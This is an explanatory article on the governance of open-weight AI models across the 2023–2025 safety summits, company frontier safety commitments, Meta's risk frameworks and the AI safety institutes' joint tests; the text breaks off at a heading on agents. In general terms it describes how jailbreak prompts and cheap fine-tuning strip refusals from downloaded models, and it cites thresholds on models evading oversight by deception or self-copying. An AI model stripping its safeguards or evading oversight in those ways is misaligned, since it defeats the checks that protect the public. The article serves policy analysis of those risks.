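# Open-weight AI at the safety summits, in the network of AI safety institutes and in the International AI Safety Report

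## What open weights are, and what the 2023 Bletchley Park summit said about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service it controls. Governments disagree about whether developers should release the weights of the most capable models. Since November 2023 they have discussed this in three connected settings: a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a network of government institutes that test advanced AI, and a scientific report chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

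### Weights, and what a download allows

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers. There may be hundreds of billions of them, according to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. Training sets their values in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in millions or billions of documents, and the numbers are adjusted to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller, curated set of data to change how it behaves, such as teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Pre-training takes the vast majority of the computing and gives the model most of its core abilities. In 2023, developing one of the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds in total.

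Someone who downloads a model's weights receives the result of its expensive initial training and can redo the cheaper fine-tuning for any purpose. A laboratory can adapt the model to a specialised task or study its internal workings, but a malicious user can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The UK government described fine-tuning to add abilities or remove safety features as relatively cheap, and judged that private use of a released model would probably go undetected.

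A user of a closed model sends in text and gets text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The developer can see and filter this traffic, suspend an account or replace the model overnight. These controls are imperfect. In 2023, simple prompts known as jailbreaks often got round a model's refusals. Researchers had also used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an openly released model without GPT-3.5's safety features. An API may even make misuse easier, because it takes less skill to use than downloaded weights.

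A developer cannot recall released weights, because every download is a complete working copy. Copies on other people's machines keep working even if the developer deletes the original file, publishes a corrected version or changes the licence. Stolen or leaked weights cannot be recalled either.

The documents of 2023 mostly call such models "open source" or "open access", and these loose terms caused confusion. Amanda Brock heads OpenUK, which represents open-source software and open data businesses. In a Politico article that OpenUK (2023) reproduced, she recalled that people at party conferences told her open source needed regulating but could not say what it was when she asked.

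### The summit and the papers written for it

The UK convened the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its subject was frontier AI, which the hosts defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leading models were closed. It also included Meta, Mistral, Stability AI, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Mozilla Foundation, which advocated openness. The Chinese attendees were the government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

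The UK published several papers in the week before the summit, none of them a statement of government policy. The discussion paper briefly set out the trade-off: open release makes a model permanently available for others to copy and alter, so people could misuse it, but open release is also essential for innovation and wider safety research.

Its companion, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), drew on more than fifty experts and covered the economics in more depth. Releasing a model openly raises the risk of malicious use and greatly increases the number of actors a regulator must deal with, but it also lets more people look for biases and faults. A market of a few closed models offers fewer opportunities for misuse, but a single undetected flaw can spread to everything built on them, and the few companies that own them may gain too much influence over their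 own regulation.

Most of the experts expected open models not to catch up with the leading laboratories, because their developers lacked money, data and computing power. The UK government noted one exception, Meta, which had the resources of a frontier company and kept releasing larger and more capable models such as Llama 2. The forecast mattered because a government supervising the frontier can treat open release as a separate, milder problem only if open models stay well behind. One of the annex's five scenarios for 2030 explored what might happen if they kept close. In it, open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents, and governments struggle to hold anyone to account across borders. The scenarios were exercises for policymakers and had no probabilities attached.

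The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was the most practical of the papers, listing measures that a frontier company might adopt. It classes open-sourcing as "irreversible deployment", the last in a sequence that runs from internal use through public release by API. It advises companies to deploy in small or reversible ways first, so that they notice harm while they can still act on it. It also advises them to weigh the dangers of open-sourcing against the benefits to researchers, which "may in some cases outweigh" the risks. The three dangers it lists are that a, released model cannot be recalled, that its safeguards can be removed, and that users might add new abilities.

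The chapter on preventing misuse deals with models offered through an API, because a company that has released a model's weights cannot use many of the methods the chapter describes.

| Measure | Model behind the developer's service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can apply them to every exchange | A downloader can leave them out |
| Training the model to refuse | Users may find prompts that get round it | A downloader can also train it away |
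| Identity checks, usage limits, bans | The developer controls the accounts | Running a copy requires no account |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can inspect usage logs | Private use leaves the developer no logs |
| Rollback or withdrawal | The developer can restore an older version or close access | Existing copies keep working |

A company that releases weights can still try to enforce its licence, but the UK government concluded that developers have significantly more ways to address misuse when they provide access through an API.

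The same paper recommended risk thresholds, which are levels of risk set in advance above which a company would not proceed without further mitigation. It also said the company should be ready to reduce access to a deployed model if it is found to cross a threshold. Companies can do this only with closed models, so a company releasing open weights has to find out whether the model crosses a threshold before it publishes them.

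### The Declaration and the roundtables

The UK government published the summit's formal statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in the name of 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. It does not mention open source, open release or model weights. The word "open" occurs once, in a promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions. The signatories warned that misuse of frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the developers of such models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation. The declaration does not exempt companies that release their weights or give them a different duty. The signatories also accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances,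 which left each country free to set its own policy on release.

The discussion took place in eight roundtables on 1 November. The UK government published summaries, agreed with the chairs, as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Four of the eight mention open models.

- **Roundtable 2**, on unpredictable advances in capability, had Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the chair. Its summary grants that open access models have benefits such as transparency and enabling research, then adds that "it is impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". It calls this a matter of particular concern for misuse, and asks for an open discussion to balance risks and benefits.
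- **Roundtable 6**, on national policy, had "approaches to open-source AI models" in its brief. Its published summary contains nothing on the subject.
- **Roundtable 7**, on international action, expected the number of countries hosting frontier systems to rise rapidly, "including open-source models which can quickly spread".
- **Roundtable 8**, on the role of scientists, wanted a discussion of open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that model size matters in it.

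Politico counted seven mentions of the issue in these summaries and took that as a sign of heavy discussion. The count is right, but two are in the briefs that the organisers set, and three are in a single paragraph from Yi's table. Only that paragraph contains an argument. The most significant gap is at Roundtable 6, because that table was discussing national policymakers' choices. Its participants may well have talked about open models, but the short published summary makes no point about them.

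Roundtable 8's remark about size suggests a way to narrow the dispute, because releasing a small model that anyone can already match raises a different question from releasing a frontier model. The summary proposes no cut-off between them. It also calls for "non-removable off switches", which would be hard to guarantee in a downloaded model because they would have to survive the kind of tampering that removes refusals.

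### What the summit left for later, and what it agreed to test

At the close, the hosts issued the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It records the decision to commission Bengio's scientific report and lists eight "more ambitious policies" for future sessions, with Korea and France due to host the next summits. Open models come sixth:

1. a legal footing for voluntary commitments, and common international standards
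2. a rule that developers must prove a model safe before deployment
3. government testing earlier in a model's life, including during training
4. standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users
5. safety testing in the setting where people use a model
6. the debate about open-source models
7. interference in elections
8. fair access to the benefits of AI

The entry on open models is also one of the least committal. Participants agreed on the need for common standards, and some suggested "gates" that a model must pass before deployment. On open source, the UK government recorded only "a debate", with no proposal. It noted that such models might pose particular risks to safety and might also promote innovation and transparency, including about safety techniques. The gates could have mattered more for open weights than the entry on open models, because a dangerous open model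 can only be stopped before deployment.

On 2 November, a smaller group took a step in that direction. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union, with ten companies and laboratories, backed testing next-generation models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after deployment. Meta and Mistral AI took part alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK contributed its new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the following year's models.

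The statement does not distinguish between open and closed release, though the order of testing and release affects the two very differently. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, the developer can add a filter or take the model down. After an open release, the same finding can be used to warn the public and inform the next release decision, but the developer cannot recall the model. Preventing harm from an open model therefore depends almost entirely on testing before release, which is not well suited to that task. The UK government had observed that researchers and users often discover abilities that earlier evaluations missed, and that better prompts, tools and fine-tuning data can cheaply improve a finished model's performance.

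*Emerging processes* partly answered this by saying that outside evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model and see a version without its safety measures, because some downloaders will end up using that version. Testing only the finished product reveals little about what people can do with its weights. The Bletchley statement did not require this access or specify what should happen if a model did badly. Meta and Mistral had joined a plan for testing without promising to withhold weights because of the results.

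### China's two positions

China signed the Declaration but is not among the participants in the testing statement. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. On the first day, they showed that there was more than one Chinese view of open models.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, called for cooperation to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters from an official translation. He argued that this was fair because countries of any size have an equal right to develop and use AI. Yi Zeng was much less sure. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes him recalling how much his generation of computer scientists had gained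 from Linux and BSD, two families of open-source operating systems, and asking whether that approach could continue for large models with such uncertain behaviour. Yi was reporting his roundtable's concerns, so his words aren't evidence of Chinese policy, but the strongest warning about open models in the summit's official record came from a roundtable with a Chinese chair.

Yi also urged every country to have something like an AI safety institute, and urged the institutes to work as a network. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), internationally connected policy specialists built a Chinese counterpart after Bletchley, known as CnAISDA, that could join talks on frontier risks and still fit China's domestic politics.

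Wu's preference for openness persisted at the Paris summit, where the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying told Bengio that open source, despite its risks, helps people find and fix vulnerabilities promptly. She said the complete opacity of some large companies' models worried her more. Bengio feared misuse but agreed that openness makes problems easier to spot, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. There have since been hints of a change. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on a World AI Conference that Xi Jinping headlined mentions media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models, but was unsure whether the reason was concern about safety or fear of losing know-how.

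### The argument between openness and caution

The dispute was sharper outside the official sessions. In the week of the summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They argued that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety naive at best and dangerous at worst.

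More than 1,800 people eventually signed. They included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had a commercial interest in the outcome, and many academics, most of whom had none. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and the chair of Roundtable 4, Marietje Schaake, also signed. Agreement among such a broad group was limited, and the signatories said openly that they differed over how developers should manage and release open models.

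The argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer is strongest when the user wants a safe system. A hospital running an open model gains when outsiders find a fault, because it will install the correction. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the faulty version, or make one. The comparison with Linux is weaker in that case, and Yi's doubts about large models support the same conclusion. The cautious side's argument also has a weakness, because users were regularly getting round the safeguards on the closed models it prefers in 2023, and a developer can respond to abuse only if it notices it.

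The two sides disagreed less about concentration of power than they seemed to. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who attended the summit, told Politico that the arguments for open source were "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun", but that a ban would give the big companies all the power. She saw "no real consensus" at her tables. Brock also argued for open alternatives on safety grounds, because they reduce the risk of systemic failure that comes from relying on one company's model. The UK's annex had made much the same point about flaws spreading through a closed market. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, wanted a "very high bar" for any restriction on open source.

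Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a post published on 7 November, after the summit, objected to the summit's focus on company self-regulation and to talk of licensing large models. It warned that speculation about existential risk could shut down open-source AI before anyone had tried more responsible ways of releasing it. The UK's advice to begin with small or reversible deployments was one such way, though it treated full release as a last step that some models might never reach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar proposal, a tiered approach in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety, and finds that governance still trails capabilities.

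Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the software platform GitHub, asked about the marginal risk of making a model openly available, meaning how much the release adds to what people could already do. He wanted regulation to target high-risk uses, whether the model is open or closed. Such rules would be hard to enforce when a model runs on a private machine, because regulators have almost no way to see how it is used. That problem doesn't affect his question about marginal risk, which nobody could answer well in 2023. Many of the summit's participants worried about biological and chemical weapons, but the UK government conceded that studies in that area had not yet compared what people could do with frontier AI with what they could do using existing tools such as web search.

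## The 2024 Seoul summit: risk thresholds without a rule on open release

The Bletchley hosts had left the debate about open-source models for later summits. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the first on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. Governments adopted two statements, and a group of companies made voluntary promises. All three texts cover the risks of frontier models, but none contains a rule on publishing weights.

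### What the governments agreed

On the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met online and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. In an annex, they backed the cooperation between safety institutes that grew into today's network. The Declaration does not address open weights. The closest wording is "commercially and publicly available AI systems", in a sentence about environmental sustainability.

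The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models in their own jurisdictions. That phrase applies equally to downloadable weights and free chatbots. The ministers did not distinguish between the two, although a company can withdraw a chatbot but not weights that people have already downloaded.

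They also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations. The risk might be severe, for example, if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by means such as deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They suggested weighing factors such as how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, the setting in which people use it, and its reach. Each of these factors tends to count against open weights, but the ministers drew no conclusion about release.

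The ministers aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France in early 2025. That did not oblige any government to adopt a threshold. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would work together on where risks become severe.

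The statement also has a passage that supporters of open models could cite. The ministers wanted small firms, universities and even individuals to have easier access to AI-related resources, while respecting intellectual property. Open weights are one way to provide this access, and cheap use of a hosted model is another.

China had signed at Bletchley but signed neither of the Seoul texts. The organisers invited it only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, so it had no part in the leaders' Declaration. China attended the ministers' sessions but was not among the governments that adopted the statement, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The UK government said that China had joined the discussions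 on AI safety but did not explain why it had not signed.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, the last three of which released open models. The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed, although the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

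The companies that favoured openness saw no conflict with what they were signing. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Nick Clegg of Meta pointed to Llama 3, the open model Meta had launched since Bletchley, and called wider access essential to innovation. Najwa Aaraj, head of the Technology Innovation Institute, said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of robust safety measures and did not mention open models.

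The commitments mention weights twice. The companies promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and insiders, and to apply robust security controls to unreleased weights. Both passages are about theft, so a company that intends to publish its weights only has to keep them safe until release.

Any limit on open release therefore has to come from the general rules on risk, which are in the first four commitments:

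- **Commitment I:** The company assesses a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It considers what the model can do, the context in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
- **Commitment II:** The company sets thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models come. Trusted outsiders should have a say, including the company's home government as appropriate.
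- **Commitment III:** The company explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour.
- **Commitment IV:** If a model reaches a threshold, the company goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

A note at the end lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment context. A company may therefore judge the same model differently depending on how it plans to offer it.

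### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company has trained a model that can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. The company rates this risk on a scale from 0 to 10 and has set its threshold at 5. (The scale is invented to keep the example simple.) Under commitment I, it first tests the model without safeguards and rates the risk at 7, which is over its threshold under commitment II.

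The company first considers a hosted service. Under commitment III it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. Testers attack the service as determined users would, and the company now puts the risk at 3. Commitment IV allows the company to launch the service.

The company then considers publishing the weights. None of these safeguards would apply to someone who downloads the model, so the risk would return to about 7 and commitment IV would forbid the release. To publish, the company would have to add a safeguard that survives retraining or remove the dangerous ability from the model itself.

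With a different threshold, the same test results lead to different decisions:

| Threshold the company sets | Hosted service, risk 3 | Released weights, risk 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 8 | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule does not mention openness, but it is stricter on open release because fewer safeguards still work once a model has been downloaded. How much stricter depends on the threshold the company sets. The company must explain its choice, but nobody can overrule it. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them. Yi Zeng, the Bletchley roundtable chair, wanted companies to make their thresholds interoperable, so that safety at one would protect others too. The most permissive company matters most for open weights, because a single release makes the ability available to everyone.

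The company also decides how hard to test. If its testers try clever prompts on the open model but never retrain it, the model may keep refusing, and the company may rate the risk at 4, below the threshold of 5. That rating would be a poor guide to the risk from a malicious downloader, who has good reason to retrain the model first.

The commitments also apply only to frontier models. An open model that is a year behind the frontier falls outside them, even if it has all the capabilities that worried the leading developers a year earlier.

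### Who published a framework

The companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit, setting out their thresholds and procedures. Four more companies signed up days before the summit opened. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's list includes Meta but none of the Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai). It also omits Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, two of the developers best known for open models outside the United States. The missing companies may have had internal procedures, but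 they had promised to publish their frameworks. Mistral has continued to release weights, most recently those of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

Like the Seoul text, the published frameworks address theft. METR found that eleven of the twelve cover the security of model weights, while nine set conditions for halting a deployment. California has since made part of the Seoul commitments law. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though developers still set their own thresholds.

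### What Meta's framework meant for open weights

Meta signed the Seoul commitments and has continued to release weights, so its rules show how they work for an open developer. It issued its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit, and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both sort models into three levels of risk.

| Level of risk | February 2025 | April 2026 |
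|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model was high-risk if it gave significant help towards one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex laboratory work. It was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta assessed each model according to its planned release and took account of tools that attackers might add. The framework set no separate limit for open weights, and Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly.

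The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* called the framework a "refreshing concession" that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised Meta for considering only misuse. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the commitment as very high-level and the threshold for cyberattacks as very high. The high threshold is the more serious problem for open weights, because even a strong rule like "do not release" has little effect if hardly any model can reach the level that triggers it. Meta said that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive numbers, and left the final decision to senior staff.

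The 2026 wording is less of a retreat from "do not release" in practice than it looks, because under the 2025 framework Meta already had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk and could then release it. Two other changes matter more for open models.

First, Meta changed the baseline. In 2025 it considered only outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools. In 2026 it specified that this meant what people could achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". The new wording makes it much harder for Meta to argue, as it could before, that its model adds little because a rival's model offers the same help. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main test, so a model no longer has to be indispensable to count as dangerous.

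The other change is that Meta's tests of open-weight models assume attackers can retrain the model, as well as send it requests and try jailbreaks as they could with a hosted one. Before releasing weights, Meta's staff are to train the model in the dangerous subject themselves, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. This rules out the weak test in the example above, where the company tried only prompts.

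Meta's framework gives an example of a requirement for models above the moderate level. On a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. A hosted model can meet these thresholds with filters. If the attacks include retraining, an open model seems unlikely to pass, so Meta would probably have to keep its weights private.

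Meta's practice has changed too. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model and promised open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its own assistant. Like the first verdict in the example, that finding applies to a service Meta controls, and releasing the weights would need a new assessment.

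By August Meta was again arguing for openness. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), it released a family of small open models, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company said that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights were open, and that the model met the release thresholds in its latest framework. Because that training can be removed, the case for the release depends mainly on what the model can do without it. Meta put detailed results in the model card but had yet to publish the full evaluation report when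 it released the weights.

Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to Kitson, Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta still tests its open models against its own framework. But the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so they may no longer apply to Meta's open releases if it openly releases only models that are behind the frontier.

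## The San Francisco meeting of November 2024 and the joint testing of Llama 3.1 405B

Six months after the Seoul summit, a network of government AI institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Three of its members had just finished the network's first joint test, which was of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The test used school mathematics and reading questions and did not cover dangerous abilities.

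### How the Network formed

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at Seoul. Its founding text was the statement on safety science that leaders had annexed to their Declaration. Italy and Germany had signed that statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

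China is not a member of the Network and had no part in the leaders' Declaration that led to it. Before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a paper by the think tank IAPS, treated China's possible inclusion as one of the questions about the Network's structure. Scientists from some governments outside the Network were due to attend the San Francisco meeting, but the membership has not changed since.

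### What the members adopted

The US hosted the meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became the Network's first chair. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members chose four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement does not mention open weights.

In the Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. An iterative assessment uses information from monitoring after deployment, which is much harder to collect when people run a model on their own machines. Released weights, however, make it easier for outsiders to reproduce an assessment. The members did not discuss these effects. Each member remained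 free to weigh risks against benefits in its own way, so governments with opposite policies on open release could all accept the text.

The members also presented a research agenda on AI-generated content, such as fake images used for fraud. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for it, according to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The US separately set up a national taskforce to test models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The Network's first test did not cover these risks, which are central to the debate over open weights.

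### How the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the test in October and November 2024, with advice from the other members. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the choices each team made. They ran the evaluations on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to learn how to make such tools work together. The Network published the results as *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

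The teams used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers:

- **GSM8K** consists of school mathematics problems written out in words.
- **SQuAD2.0** tests reading comprehension. Some questions have no answer in the passage, which shows whether a model will invent one.
- **MMMLU** tests a model in fourteen languages. Only the US institute ran it.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
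|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Worked examples in the SQuAD2.0 prompt | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning on SQuAD2.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions on SQuAD2.0 | Basic | Basic | Prescriptive |

#### Mathematics: the same model, 6.5 points apart

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%.

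The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) the model could write and to the parser, the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

An invented problem shows how this can happen. Maya has four boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. How many are left? The correct answer is 39. Suppose the parser takes the last number in the text.

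| What the model writes | Number the parser takes | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39. The answer is 39. | 39 | Correct |
| 4 × 12 = 48. (The token limit cuts off the rest.) | 48 | Wrong |
| 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39, so she has 39 of her 48 pencils. | 48 | Wrong |

In the second case, the model was on course to solve the problem, and the fix would be a higher token limit. In the third, it did solve the problem, and the fix would be a better parser.

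Without the comparison, Singapore might have had no reason to doubt its score of 89.9%. The error made the model look less capable than it was, which does little harm in a mathematics test. In a test for dangerous abilities, a similar error could lead a developer to release weights that it cannot recall. Even after the correction, the UK and US scores differed by 1.6 points, more than their stated margins combined.

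#### Reading: different prompts, different scores

The teams scored SQuAD2.0 with F1, which gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie". Two of its three words match, so precision is 2/3. It includes both required words, so recall is 1. F1 is then 0.8, or 80 on the table's scale, so the model loses 20 points for adding one word to a correct answer. If a question has no answer, the model gets full marks for declining to answer and zero for inventing an answer.

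The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's and 5.2 above Singapore's. The teams had deliberately written different prompts, so this time there was no bug to fix. The US team had spent extra time optimising its prompt for this benchmark. Detailed instructions can raise F1 just by making the answers shorter, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model understood the passages better. The US also differed from the UK in both reasoning and instructions, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

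The teams discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompts, which would be more informative than a single score. For open-weight models, the top of that range matters most, because people who download a model can keep improving their prompts for as long as they like.

#### Fourteen languages

On MMMLU, the model did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US team had given its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. The Network published no scores for this part of the testing. The members concluded that native speakers should help with future tests.

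### What the pilot left untested

The institutes said they were exploring questions of method rather than trying to produce "novel or safety-oriented results". They also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning leading models already scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

The published account describes no test of whether Llama could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, no attempt to bypass the model's refusals, and no test of a version retrained to remove them. A score of 96% in school mathematics is not evidence for or against Meta's decision to release the weights. Meta had already released them, so the pilot was not the pre-release testing that governments and companies had backed at Bletchley.

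### Why an open model suits joint testing

The Network did not explain why it chose an open model, but open models have practical advantages for joint testing. Each institute can run its own copy without the developer's permission. It can keep that copy unchanged and repeat a test a year later, whereas the developer of a closed model may update it between tests. Institutes can also retrain an open model to see what it does without its safeguards.

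Institutes can also test closed models jointly. The US and UK institutes did so before one model's deployment, according to NIST. But testing a closed model before launch requires the developer's cooperation.

Running separate copies of a model can also make results harder to compare. The Network warned that results may depend on the version of the model, the hardware or cloud service, and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and about 405 gigabytes at one byte each. An institute with less hardware might choose the smaller version, which can answer slightly differently. Two institutes could then believe they were testing the same model when they were not. The teams did not attribute the gap on GSM8K to quantization or hosting, but they had to rule out such causes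 before they could trust a comparison.

### The later exercises

The Network has published two more joint exercises since the pilot. All three exercises included open-weight models. None of the models named in the first two was Chinese, and the Network withheld the names in the third.

| Exercise | Models tested | Weights | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | None |
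| February 2025, languages and cybersecurity | Mistral Large (Mistral), Gemma 2 27B (Google) | Both open | None |
| July 2025, agents: fraud and data leaks | Models A and B | A closed, B open | Not disclosed |
| July 2025, agents: cybersecurity | Models E and F | Both open | Not disclosed |

#### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, was the first to test safeguards. Singapore's institute put about 700 prompts to each model in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers then checked the grades.

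Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. Vij and colleagues did not say which results were Mistral's and which were Google's.

Australia and Japan reran some of the tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up changed the results, the kind of check that open weights make easy. The jailbreaks, however, were all prompts, so they tested refusals only in the models as published.

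The UK also led tests of Mistral Large's hacking skills in English and other languages. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network warned against treating either set of results as an indication that a model was unsafe or "appropriate for release". Given that warning, the exercise could not be used to settle arguments about open weights.

#### Agents

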